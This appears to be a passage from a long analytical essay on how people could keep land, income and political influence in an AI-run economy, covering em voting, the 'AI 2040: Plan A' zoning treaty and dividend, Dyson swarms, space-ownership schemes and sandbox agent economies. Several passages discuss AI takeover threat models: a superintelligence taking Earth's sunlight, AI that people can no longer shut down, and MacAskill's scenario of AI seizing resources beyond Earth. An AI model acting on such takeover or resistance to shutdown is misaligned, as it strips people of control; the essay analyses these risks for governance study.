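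If people's share of the machine economy kept falling, ownership would give them less and less influence over it, and other institutions might not make up for the loss. Hanson thinks one vote for each em would work badly, since ems can copy themselves, and that votes weighted by speed are more practical. If the same rule covered humans, a person would have a thousandth of a typical em's vote. He also suggests that cities might use decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of different policies and the authorities follow the prices. Humans could bet too, but a typical em would experience about eleven months while a human slept for eight hours. Hanson expects ems to be grateful to humans but not to respect them.

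Salib and Goldstein describe people who already own property but can't vote. American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections, and those of foreign companies. Governments seldom tax either group so heavily that its rights become worthless, because they would lose the benefit of its work and investment. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs could likewise be secure under a human government without political rights. Under a government run by machines, people would be without the vote, and if they neither worked nor brought in anything new, the government would lose very little by taxing them heavily.

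Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions. If the same courts applied the same rules to ems and humans, it would be harder to turn the law against humans alone. People might then stay comfortable for a long time. But owning property wouldn't give them votes or a veto, which they would need to help set the tax on their land or the limits on the machine cities' emissions.

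## The zoned Earth of "AI 2040: Plan A"

Governments could also draw the boundary themselves instead of leaving it to landowners. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a treaty confines machine-run industry to special zones, people live in dense new towers or in the towns they already have, and 99% of the world stays much as it was. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) arrives within a few years and leads to disaster. *Plan A* instead recommends what the American government should do, year by year, and describes what the group thinks would follow. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

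### A deal between rivals

The zones depend on an agreement between the United States and China, which the American president proposes in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race to superintelligence, so it would gain from an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat.

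Plan A relies on control of computer chips. Training an advanced AI system takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make them, and the data centres that house them are too large and use too much power to hide. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes the first year. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all training of new models stops. Companies can keep running the models they have, while monitoring devices check that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Most of the world then joins, and the group becomes the Consortium.

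In 2030 research starts again under four principles. Progress goes only as fast as safety allows, companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The growth in computing power also has to be reversible in case the deal collapses, so the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could easily destroy them. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. These AI systems spend the next few years working out how to make a superintelligence safe, and development resumes in 2040.

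The authors think Plan A probably won't happen. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, gives odds of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Hamamoto reports that five of the authors gave estimates ranging from 3% to 15%, citing a supplement by one of them, Eli Lifland. The interview's looser wording may explain the difference. The same five put the chance of an unrestrained race at 25–50%.

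Even if the world adopts the plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and Lifland puts the chance of a great future at 42%. If Lifland's figure is right, the chance that the world both adopts Plan A and reaches a great future is about 1–6%.

One of the main doubts is whether China would agree to the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China makes more robots, batteries and electricity than the US. China might therefore not believe that it needs an invasive treaty to avoid defeat. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China caught up, the US would have more reason to want the deal.

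### Factories, towers and everything else

By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory, which *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes from the scenario:

- Industrial special economic zones hold gigantic strip mines and city-sized factories full of robots, with no people.
- Arcologies are tall complexes of homes and shops with nature all around them. They stand close to beaches and cities, but not so close that zoning rules would block them.
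- Historic and nature preserves are everything else, or 99% of the world. Yosemite, Paris, San Francisco and New York look about the same as in 2025, with many more tourists.

The mines, factories and towers all have to fit into one per cent of the world's land, which is about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia.

The industrial zones are mainly a form of arms control. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the US would gain a ninefold advantage after ten years and could crush China. Somebody might also use the technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon. The members therefore agree to restrict AI-assisted growth to places that all of them can monitor. Alexander adds that the zones also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

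The preserves are a weaker kind of reserved territory than they first appear, because they exclude heavy machine industry but not machines in general. Robots build the new apartment blocks, and AI systems do office work for companies everywhere. The towns survive, but most of the work people did in them disappears. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 17% for 2038, taken from the scenario's dashboard.

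### Permits and the Citizen's Dividend

People in this world live mainly on a state payment funded through limits on machines. The Consortium caps the growth of robot and computer production at a factor of four a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes the American cap for 2032 as 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Running a robot requires a permit, which costs about $200,000. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, says the permits are auctioned.

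The permit price is high because the cap makes robots scarce. If a robot costs $20,000 to build and will earn its owner $220,000 over its working life, a buyer can pay up to $200,000 for the right to run it. Without a cap, companies would build robots until competition drove those earnings down towards the building cost. The cap keeps the earnings high, and the permit fee moves most of them to the government. Customers also pay more for robot work than they would in an open market.

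The American government then pays out most of the fees as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* and Hamamoto both put the payment at $45,000 per adult in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Hamamoto gives these figures in 2025 dollars. Alexander puts it at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, possibly from another draft. Alexander also explains that the government ties the payment to the production of computing power.

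Permit revenue would cover the first payment. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $45,000 would cost about $12 trillion. Eighty million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, before any fees for computing power.

The later payment is much larger relative to the economy. In the scenario, American output grows by about 50% in 2032 and a little over 80% a year from 2033. If output was $30 trillion in 2025 and grew 3% a year through 2031, it would reach about $54 trillion in 2032 and $313 trillion in 2035. The dividend would take 23% of output in 2032 and 86% in 2035. Payments of Alexander's $1.6 million would add up to more than the country's entire output. Faster growth before 2032, or a different way of adjusting for falling prices, would lower these shares. Even so, the state would be distributing most of the country's output to the people by the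 mid-2030s.

World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes. The footnote read "200x orders of magnitude", and the reader doubted it. Growth of 50% in 2032 and 80% in each of the next seven years multiplies output by about 92. If output instead doubled in each of those seven years, it would grow 192-fold, so the footnote fits growth of close to one doubling a year, the limit Kokotajlo says the countries agree on.

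Whether an economy can grow that fast is disputed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* guesses 30–60% a year, under restrictions it expects to be weaker than those the scenario's authors want. Over seven years, that would multiply output by 6 to 27, compared with 61 at 80% a year. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect American output to stay close to its historical trend until 2030, and they put the chance of exceptionally rapid progress at 14%. The scenario's 50% growth comes in 2032, so ordinary growth in 2030 would not rule it out.

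Payments under this plan depend heavily on citizenship. Adults outside the US and China, which has its own AI boom, get an average of $1,200 a year in 2032. By 2035 they get about $9,000 in Hamamoto's account or $10,000 in Benzinga's. An American adult would then receive at least a hundred times as much as an adult in Nigeria or Brazil. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls the gap "a concession to political reality" and doesn't defend it as fair.

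The dividend avoids one weakness of living on property, because people don't have to own anything to receive it. The fees also fall on whoever runs the machines, whereas a heavy land tax would fall on people who own little except land. But recipients depend on a government that no longer needs their work, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, and Kokotajlo worries in the interview about citizens who are all "just mouths to feed". Voters who live on permit fees would also have a reason to want more permits whenever those brought in more money, and more robots would eventually need more land.

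### Who guards the boundaries

Each country regulates its own companies and the others check on it, but no world government runs the zones. The US and China jointly make the important decisions, while other countries take part as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These other countries accept the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

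The plan is much more detailed about inspection than about settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans what most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think unsafe.

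The essay objects that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. If bargaining fails, the only penalty left in the plan is for governments to destroy each other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows when missiles are in the air, but whether a rival was about to build a superintelligence would be a matter of expert opinion. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its rival depended on them more. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought the arrangement was better than none.

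The same gap affects the zone boundaries. If a Chinese factory zone spread a few kilometres into a preserve, the US would be very unlikely to respond by destroying the data centres that both economies depended on. It might not object at all, because the treaty exists to stop either side from gaining a military advantage, and a few kilometres of preserve wouldn't provide one. People who lived on that land would need their own government to defend them.

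The robot cap would be hard to agree on. A per-capita limit would shrink China's lead over the US, and the US would reject a limit based on how many robots each country already had. *AI 2040: Plan A* points out that negotiators would also have to define "robot". The review also notes some risk that the cap would divide American parties, with Democrats wanting a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

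Inspection would reduce privacy. AI companies could promise some customers that they would keep no record of their conversations, but the plan limits the computing power for this to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It allows a million times as much, up to 100 billion, for services with no such promise. The critical essay argues that governments could read almost everything, because businesses and political campaigns would all depend on AI by then. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under an unrestrained race. A government that reads its opponents' plans can hold elections and rarely lose them, so the limit on private computing matters as much to people's influence as the zones do.

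Formally, people keep considerable influence outside their own towns until 2040, because they elect the governments that set the cap, share out the fees and draw the zones. "AI 2040: Plan A" also predicts that AI forecasting tools will make voters and politicians wiser. But Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions, while other countries act as they naturally would. The scenario therefore describes what good government could do with the zones, but does not explain why a government would keep governing well for people it didn't need.

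"AI 2040: Plan A" expects AI to be trustworthy around 2040, when people hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear weapons and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Hamamoto describes a wider handover, after which people could no longer shut the machines down. People would then control the zones only as long as the AI systems kept respecting their decisions.

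### Who looks after 99% of the world

Governments now protect about 18% of the world's land for nature and are struggling to reach their goal of 30% by 2030. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* gives these figures and asks how the scenario reaches 99% six years later, even allowing for the cities and historic places included in that figure. The essay finds almost no explanation beyond a remark that the robot economy is moving most of its activity into space. It isn't clear whether a preserve is a nature reserve, which keeps people out, or a conservation area, where people continue to live.

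People might leave the old towns as jobs disappear and an arcology offers the best life on a fixed income. But buildings rot without maintenance, and a park like Yosemite needs people to repair its paths and monitor its wildlife. Much of this work now depends on small budgets and volunteers. Places that everybody had left would turn wild and no longer look as they did in 2025.

The scenario's figures make this kind of abandonment unlikely in the US. A family with two dividends of $1 million a year could stay where it was and pay for a new roof, but it would have more trouble finding a house. Hamamoto notes that manufactured goods get cheap in the scenario while land gets more expensive, so tenants in Paris or San Francisco could lose their homes to richer bidders. In a country where wages had disappeared and the payment was $9,000 a year, many people might have to leave.

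The other possibility is a planned move, which the essay describes as sinister and about as much work as Plan A. Somebody would have to decide whose neighbourhood became a warehouse district and what to do about residents who refused to sell. In the scenario, a relative of one family gets a huge sum for land inside an industrial zone, but the story doesn't cover what would happen to a neighbour who turned the money down. Existing law often lets the state force a sale. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take people's houses for a private development, which the developer never built. Leaving the decision to the market wouldn't help much, because only the richest communities would get themselves preserved.

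One of several readers who defended the scenario thought that AI could do the maintenance, and that if it couldn't, the world would not yet be changing fast enough for the problem to be urgent. The essay had already argued that much of the knowledge involved is local and unwritten, and that robots may be too scarce to spare for old buildings while the cap lasts. Scarcity would matter less as the number of robots grew. If the cap quadrupled every year, it would rise from 80 million American robots in 2032 to about 5 billion in 2035, and a small fraction of those could maintain a great many roofs.

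The same reader expected machines to need at most 1% of the Earth's surface, and probably between ten and ten thousand times less, so they might run short of minerals or energy but not of room. This is plausible for factories but much less so for their power supply. If solar farms covered the whole 1% of land that the scenario leaves outside the preserves, and produced a typical average of 10 watts per square metre, they would supply about three-quarters of the energy the world uses today. An economy 200 times larger would need nuclear power, enormous gains in efficiency or a rapid move into space.

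Farming is a bigger obstacle to the preserves than industry, because crops and pasture cover about a third of the world's land. Either the preserves include working farms, in which case machines or people still manage a large part of them, or food production moves indoors. One reader thought indoor farms could free much of this land if electricity and labour became cheap. Indoor farms would also increase demand for power.

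Another reader suggested that most inhabited places are already preserves. Zoning rules keep San Francisco from changing quickly, so the scenario only requires those rules to stay in force while new building goes elsewhere. This is the best explanation anyone gave of how old neighbourhoods might survive without a grand plan. It works well for rich cities with strict rules but badly for fast-growing ones such as Lagos and Dhaka, where much is built without permission.

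The essay's author replied that the towers are located where they are to escape these same rules. Planning law is meant to protect things that everyone shares, so a new kind of city that grows by avoiding it sets a dangerous precedent. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't rule out the towers. Strict rules in old cities are a major reason housing is scarce, and a government could keep them there while allowing towers on empty land. It would then need a rule about where the towers had to stop. Extra tourists would also bring pressure to build in the preserves, since they need hotels, roads and landing places, which change the places they come to see.

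### Zones for data centres today

More than 5,400 special economic zones already exist, according to *Spread of Dubai-style urbanism "quite terrifying" says Quinn Slobodian*, a Dezeen interview with a historian of such zones. Most of them use looser trade rules to attract investors.

Some governments now create zones for AI. Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, with the first at Culham in Oxfordshire. The zones offer developers faster planning decisions and grid connections. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and the power plants to run them.

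Like the scenario's industrial zones, these zones clear land for machines, and a finished data centre needs few staff. But they don't protect any land outside. Plan A keeps machine industry out of everywhere except its zones, whereas a company that can't get into a British growth zone can apply to build somewhere else under ordinary planning law. Each new growth zone therefore adds to the land available for machines without putting any other land off limits. Plan A also makes companies pay for every robot and shares out the proceeds, while today's governments compete for data centres with favourable terms and hope to recover the cost through taxes and growth.

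The Netherlands has come closer to the scenario's rule. In 2022 its government stopped new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and use at least 70 megawatts, except in parts of two northern municipalities. It wanted to save scarce land and electricity. The rule shows that a rich democracy can keep one kind of machine activity out of nearly all its territory while that activity is still a small part of the economy. It doesn't cover smaller data centres or robot factories, and a later government could repeal it.

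## Earth for people, space for machines

Machine industry confined to one per cent of the land will eventually run short of energy, minerals or room. Space has far more of all three, so the territory reserved for people could be the whole Earth, while machine industry expands across the rest of the solar system and perhaps beyond.

### One part in 2.2 billion

The Earth looks cheap to spare because it catches so little sunlight. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². A planet of radius *r* blocks a disc of that sphere with an area of π*r*². The planet's share of the light is

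share = π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)²

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. This figure comes from dividing Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, by twice its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, and squaring the result. For an economy that doubles every year, giving up that share of sunlight is like a delay of a fiftieth of a second.

This describes a machine economy that has already spread through the solar system. One that was just starting would have its mines, factories and launch sites on the Earth, and would lose nearly everything by leaving. Giving up the Earth also looks like the smallest loss when it is measured in sunlight. The planet contains about half of the material in the four inner planets, so builders who wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up much more by leaving it alone.

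Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight that reaches Earth just because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault would never miss it, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. A machine that seeks energy and is indifferent to people gets slightly more energy by taking their sunlight too.

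Some people hope that humans could pay for the sunlight, since trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that they are assuming both sides will go on existing and ignoring the possibility that the stronger side will seize the weaker side's land. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something machines valued more than what the machines could make with it. He also doesn't expect machines to be content with a modest amount of energy, because a company that built such a system would replace it with a more ambitious and more profitable one.

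Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not by itself prove that machines would leave the Earth to people. But a faint preference for leaving people their home, or a habit of respecting property that machines keep up for their own reasons, might be enough if it meant giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, though not if it meant giving up one part in ten. Machines that cared only about people's survival could take the planet and keep everyone alive on much less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

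### Shade, heat and the Sun itself

A machine economy that used most of the Sun's energy would probably collect it with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a swarm that orbits very close to its star and reduces the light that escapes. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a reason to build it there: adding material beyond a small, hot sphere adds very little return. But collectors that close to the Sun would be between it and the Earth. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) concludes that a complete sphere would make other life on Earth much less likely to survive. If the collectors used their energy on the spot, it would still leave as infrared heat, which might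 keep the Earth warm but wouldn't let plants grow.

The builders could leave a gap, but it would have to be much larger than one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and a gap through which the whole Sun is visible from the Earth has to be nearly as wide as the Sun. For collectors at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, or 15 million kilometres, the gap's radius would be about 630,000 kilometres. By the same formula, the gap would take up about one part in 2,300 of the swarm, nearly a million times the original figure. However, collectors further out could catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed the Earth.

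Little sunlight would still be lost, but orbiting collectors would keep crossing the gap, and each would have to turn edge-on as it passed. All the owners would have to cooperate for as long as anyone lived on Earth. The 2014 paper points out that a swarm may need no central planning and could grow out of the demands of many independent groups. In that case, there might be nobody who could make them all turn their collectors.

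Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet rather than shade it. Peters (2025) calculates this effect for solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. A complete sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would raise the planet's temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C, which pv magazine compares to the warming the planet is already on course for. The swarm's silicon alone would weigh nearly twice as much as the Moon.

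That swarm covers only 22% of the sphere, so keeping Earth habitable in this design means the machines give up more than three quarters of the power a complete swarm at the same distance would collect. The machines might instead build the whole sphere and cool the planet artificially, but then people would depend on whoever ran the cooling system.

Machines might also want the Sun for its material. *On eating the sun*, a 2025 essay, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which makes it the best nearby source of matter and energy for computers. Keeping the Earth habitable would mean leaving the Sun alone, and with it over 99% of the solar system's mass, though a civilisation spread across the galaxy would be giving up only one star among more than a hundred billion. A reader of the essay replied that people would keep the Sun under any vaguely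 democratic system, because most of them would want to keep living on Earth. This is plausible, but it assumes that people still have a vote on what happens to the Sun. They would need some influence beyond the Earth to keep the Earth habitable.

### A share of space for everyone

People who kept only the Earth would own a shrinking part of a growing economy. One remedy is to give them a stake in space before machine industry gets there. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, about 2017) develops an idea that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler called Inheritance Day. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal share of all unowned resources in space. People could keep their shares forever or sell them. There would be no second distribution, so parents would have to provide for later children out of their own shares.

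Peterson and colleagues, like Restrepo, expect human skills to lose nearly all their economic importance once AGI arrives. They also expect extraordinary returns to capital. People without capital would then have nothing to offer, and giving them existing capital means taking it from owners who will resist. Repeated redistribution also seems to reward large families, which creates more opposition. Space has no owners to resist, so they think distributing it once may be the least disruptive way to keep people well off.

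They prefer it to homesteading, in which the first to occupy a place owns it, because races waste money. Suppose an asteroid is worth $10 billion and five companies each spend $2 billion trying to reach it first. The winner makes a profit, but the five together have spent everything the asteroid was worth. If people hold clear titles from the beginning, they can sell the asteroid to whoever has the best use for it. This argument relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that when bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in efficient use no matter who owned them first.

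An equal share of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people more than 2,000 times the energy that the whole world uses now. Because nobody has experience managing property like this, Peterson and colleagues would hand over only a small part of each share at first, and only that part could be traded. A trust would hold the rest and release it gradually, as rich families do with a child's inheritance. Someone who sold the first part for too little would still receive most of their share later.

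The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to define an equal share, since people will disagree about what an asteroid or a distant star is worth. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but fair division is much harder among billions. Poland offers a partial model. When it privatised state companies after communism, it put many of the shares into competing funds and gave 27 million people vouchers for stakes in those funds.

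A title to an asteroid is also worth little unless somebody enforces it. Drexler's plan depended on "active shields", automated defences that would protect owners from attack and theft. Without protection like this, a company already mining the asteroid would have no reason to pay its owner.

### Tickets to the universe

*AI 2040: Plan A* ends with a similar distribution on a much larger scale. People receive tickets to parts of the universe, which they can settle or sell. Certain rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere. The scenario's supplement on space suggests a waiting period before people can sell. It also discusses releasing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a thousand years.

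*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to letting people sell their tickets at all, because anyone who was rich before AGI could buy up other people's tickets and make the inequality of one particular decade permanent. The essay argues that this would affect more than luxuries. If people can live for as long as they have usable energy, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Expecting such a future would also give people a reason to grab what they could before AGI arrived, and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains.

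The essay compares the tickets to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers took control within a decade. Peterson and colleagues' gradual trust would slow such a takeover but not rule it out. The essay proposes an outright thousand-year ban on selling the shares, leasing them or borrowing against them, much as people can't sell their organs or their Social Security benefits. Alternatively, governments could distribute everything within the first 1,000 light-years now and decide on each further shell later. One reader objected that people might copy themselves to win the later rounds. The essay's author would count all the copies as one person.

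People would sell their tickets sooner if they badly needed money. Together the tickets would be worth far more than everything on Earth, so the rich could not buy most of them at anything near their eventual value. But someone with no wage and no dividend might sell a claim to a galaxy for far less to pay the rent. In the scenario, American adults receive $10 million a year by 2040, so few of them would be that desperate. Adults in poorer countries, whose payments are much smaller, would be more likely to sell early.

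The scenario acknowledges that slavery and torture are hard to define, especially for new kinds of minds, and expects superintelligent AI to help. Bans on them would also be hard to enforce over long distances. News of a crime 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and help would take at least as long to get there, so the enforcers would have to travel with the settlers. The bans would also permit a great deal. For example, a sect could ask its AI systems to keep its descendants faithful for a million years without enslaving or torturing anyone. A right to leave would help the descendants only if they knew of somewhere else to go and had a way to get there.

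### Putting off the land grab

The philosopher William MacAskill would rather delay dividing up space until people understand the choice better. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he warns that the first country or company to capture the Sun's energy output could outgrow all the others without using force. He thinks the world may well end up with a rule of "seizers keepers", where whoever takes something first keeps it indefinitely.

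MacAskill lists several kinds of restriction without settling on one. Countries could ban owning or using certain resources, or more than a certain amount. They could require international approval for each claim, or sign non-binding agreements. The rules could cover the number of objects in orbit, the use of asteroids and planets, or only what lies beyond the solar system. A new law or treaty might include a clause allowing journeys to other stars only by international agreement, or only for science. MacAskill thinks such a clause would meet little resistance today, because governments don't expect anyone to make the journey soon.

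For the same reason, he suggests rules that apply only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that thinks this will never happen gives up nothing by agreeing. But a trigger meant for machine industry would have to count only what is produced and used in space. Industry estimates already put the space economy at about $600 billion a year, more than 0.5% of world output, and most of that is satellite services and navigation for people on the ground.

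It would also leave little time. A space economy that doubled every year would overtake the Earth's about seven years after reaching the trigger. MacAskill thinks governments may have only a few years' warning before large-scale settlement begins. The rules, inspectors and penalties would need to be in place before the trigger. The temptation to break the rules would be extreme, because he estimates that leaving space alone lowers the ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold.

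### The case for first come, first served

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), think these worries underrate markets. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. An owner who can't make the best use of a resource gains by selling it to someone who can. Holding out for a higher price gives others a reason to invent a substitute. Owning a resource also doesn't give anyone a monopoly on ideas for using it.

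Goldstein and Salib argue that common ownership would slow growth, because people have little reason to improve what everybody owns and tend to take too much of it. If everything were instead divided equally among all people, a company might need a million people's consent to mine one asteroid. It would spend a fortune on negotiations, and the last few owners to agree could demand almost any price. They conclude that clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of property tend to work best, even if whoever arrives first simply takes them.

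MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that trade might stop once people had divided up space. They reason that if two owners both want as much as possible and don't mind when they get it, anything one gains the other loses. Goldstein and Salib answer that the owners can still specialise. One civilisation might get better at propulsion and another at turning matter into computers, and both would gain by exchanging what they learned. Speed matters even to patient owners, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year.

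The objection to small shares is strong for asteroids but weaker for stars, because the galaxy has more than ten stars for every person alive. Funds like Poland's would help in both cases. If eight billion people pooled their shares in 800 competing funds, each fund would act for ten million owners and could manage a sensibly sized bundle. People could then own space equally without negotiating individually.

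The history of Standard Oil supports a narrower conclusion than Goldstein and Salib need. The American government could break the company up in 1911 because it was much stronger than the company, but the owner of a large part of the Sun's energy output might be stronger than any government. Trade also moves resources towards those who can pay most for them. In an economy run by machines, the buyers could be other machines, so ownership might spread widely without any of it returning to people. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to correct this through taxes and redistribution, which requires a government that people control and that can collect taxes in space.

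### Who can own space now

Present law doesn't settle who may own resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of space, including the Moon and planets, as their territory, but MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid, though it gives them no title to the asteroid itself. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Countries that sign the US-led Artemis Accords, which are non-binding, accept that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

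A company can therefore own a ton of metal from an asteroid, at least under some national laws, but no recognised authority can give it the asteroid itself. The shares of Inheritance Day, the tickets in *AI 2040* and permanent first-come claims would all need new law. Solar collectors need less new law, because they belong to whoever builds them and the treaty doesn't limit their number. The treaty does require countries to act with due regard for each other's interests, which is a vague protection against someone shading the Earth.

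The treaty also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise them. This gives people on Earth real influence over what happens in space as long as they control their governments and space companies need something from those governments. In the early years the companies would depend on Earth for rockets, chips and customers. Once machines in the asteroid belt could build more machines from local materials, a government that withdrew a company's licence could do little to stop it. An industry that collected 1% of the Sun's output would have about 22 million times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. It could darken or overheat the planet, and people would have no comparable threat to make in return.

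MacAskill describes such a future when he considers how an AI takeover might go less badly. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence and leave them a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth, while it controlled the resources outside the solar system. People would then fully control their own territory but have no say beyond it, and they would keep that control only as long as the AI left the Sun alone.

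People would have more influence if they held shares in space as well as the Earth, provided they kept those shares and could enforce the votes or leases attached. Claims that expired would also help, because the holders would have to renegotiate. MacAskill recommends temporary arrangements for space and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The United States had to offer terms that the other members would accept. Machine companies in space would have a similar reason to bargain, but only as long as they needed people's consent to keep what they held.

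## A separate market for AI agents

The proposals so far put a boundary around people, or around what people own. A government could instead put the boundary around the machines' trade and leave people the ordinary economy. AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would deal with each other in a separate market. They would have to meet certain terms to deal with the shops, banks and power companies that people use.

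Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, work out this idea in detail in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call such a market a sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In computing, a sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without damaging anything else.

### By accident or by design

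Somebody can design a sandbox economy in advance, or it can arise by accident as companies release agents and the agents start buying from each other. Sandbox economies also vary in permeability, which is how much events inside the market affect the economy outside, and vice versa. In an accidental market with no barriers, AI agents would be taking part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless somebody acts.

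Events since then fit their prediction. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures for x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services without asking a person each time. On one network, agents had made about 1,500 of these payments by the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million a little over a year later. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Agents typically pay with a digital token worth one US dollar, so their money is barely separate from everyone else's.

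No single company or government can decide how permeable the market is, because it depends on everybody's choices. A bank that refuses to deal with agents may lose their business to a bank that accepts them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think a designed barrier will be hard to achieve even if most people want one.

They also say that a completely sealed market "would be useless". Agents in a sealed market might design a good medicine, but no patient could take it. The agents would also need electricity and chips from outside. The market is valuable because it affects the real world, but any channel that lets the benefits out could let harm out too. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), calls this the leakage problem.

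### Budgets, missions and identity checks

Some people will have much better agents than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division of resources fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

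Suppose Ana and Ben get 100 credits each. Ana needs an answer to a medical question tonight, while Ben wants some videos edited by the weekend. Ana's agent wins tonight's computing slot for 60 credits and keeps 40, and Ben's agent gets a later slot for 10 and keeps 90. The result passes Dworkin's test if neither Ana nor Ben would rather have the other's slot and remaining credits.

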